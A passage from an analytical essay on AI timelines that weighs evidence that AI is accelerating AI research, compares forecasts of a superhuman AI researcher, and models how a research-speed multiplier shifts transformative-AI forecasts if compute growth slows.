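Five days after METR published its study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They also calculate that AI is making total progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

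They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it. They give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
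|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up from AI per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least stable. When Lifland and colleagues also kept only the runs in which AI's effect was 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later, because growth in the model otherwise tends to be faster than that. The methods in the five rows are also not fully independent, since several use METR's estimate and all extrapolate from about a year of rapid change. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but agrees that forecasts should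 have moved earlier.

Faster research alone can't reconcile these forecasts with the running example. At 1.83 OOMs a year, the running example gives a 12% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2027. For that chance to reach 35%, the frontier would have to advance more than five OOMs in a year. Lifland and colleagues must either expect very rapid acceleration during 2027 or think that the requirement is much closer than an even spread over 12 OOMs implies. AI that can automate all white-collar work is also a slightly earlier milestone than a transformed economy.

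### The sceptics' case

In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd questioned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether a few unusually good results showed any acceleration from AI research. He suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or might have made a one-off jump in training compute. METR's study has since made the compute explanation unlikely. Catching up is still a plausible explanation for part of the effect, since adding other companies' models shrinks the estimate.

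The more lasting objection is that experiments need compute. In informal polls and interviews at Anthropic, users of its best internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, this gain raised algorithmic progress only 2.6-fold, as one would expect if researchers often wait for chips. But they may well be wrong, because people find such speed-ups hard to judge, as METR warned in a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey. METR's own trial in early 2025 had found that AI made experienced programmers 20% slower. METR says a follow-up with newer tools was unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI.

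METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithmic ideas would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months. This is substantial evidence against such bottlenecks because METR saw the internal figures, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis and METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The finding also covers only a year in which Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

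Sceptics also doubt that AI can automate messy work. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with easily checked answers, unlike many of the things people do at work. OpenAI's researchers say that agents still lack research taste and that people came up with nearly all the central ideas behind the company's latest models. But one researcher said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had supplied key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

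This objection is weaker against AI speeding up AI research than against full automation. AI research is unusually easy to measure, because researchers can check whether an experiment lowers the loss or raises a score. AI could speed up this work greatly while remaining poor at messier jobs, such as managing a hospital. Those jobs would then be a reason to put more probability on high compute requirements, but the frontier could still move quickly towards those requirements.

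History supports the third objection, that ideas get harder to find. Past algorithmic progress was fairly steady while the number of researchers and their compute grew many times over, which suggests that each further gain took more effort. AI can now increase that effort much faster than hiring can. Between May and October, agents' work at OpenAI grew elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, whereas OpenAI took about four years to increase its workforce tenfold. An hour of an agent's work is worth less than an hour of a researcher's, so total research effort has grown less than elevenfold.

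The evidence suggests that the multiplier is above 1 today and will rise somewhat further, since agents are still improving. It doesn't show that λ is large enough relative to β for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

### After compute growth slows

Without feedback, the slowdown in compute growth cuts the running example's yearly probability from 7.2% to 2.1%. Doubling algorithmic progress both before and after the slowdown raises these figures to 10.4% and 3.3%. The probability still falls by more than two-thirds, so a constant multiplier barely changes the proportional drop.

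After the slowdown, physical growth adds 0.15 OOMs a year and algorithmic progress 0.18. To keep the yearly probability at 7.2%, the multiplier m has to satisfy

0.15 + 0.18 × m = 1.08

which gives about 5.3. AI would have to make algorithmic progress more than five times as fast as people alone could make it with the same, slowly growing supply of experimental compute.

The next table compares five assumptions. In the two cases where the multiplier rises, it starts at 1 at the end of 2026 and doubles with every three OOMs of effective compute. In the last column, the slowdown comes at the end of 2028 instead.

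| Multiplier | Probability by end of 2031, no slowdown | Median, no slowdown | Median, slowdown at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 36% | End of 2033 | Mid-2045 |
| Stays at 2 | 52% | Late 2031 | Late 2037 |
| Stays at 2.6 | 61% | Early 2031 | Spring 2035 |
| Rises from 1 to a ceiling of 3 | 54% | Autumn 2031 | Early 2037 |
| Rises from 1 without a ceiling | 66% | Mid-2031 | Spring 2036 |

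Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research moves the median forecast by two or three years if compute keeps growing, and by about eight to ten if compute growth slows in 2028. The effect is larger with a slowdown because algorithmic progress accounts for less than half of the frontier's rate of advance before it and more than half afterwards.

The yearly probability after the slowdown depends on whether the multiplier has a ceiling. Without one, it falls from 9.6% to 3.1% when growth slows at the end of 2028, then climbs back to 7.2% by early 2036. With a ceiling of 3, it recovers only to 4.5%, and the forecast keeps its long, thin tail. The most likely cause of such a ceiling is a shortage of compute for experiments, which would be most severe when developers could no longer afford many more chips.
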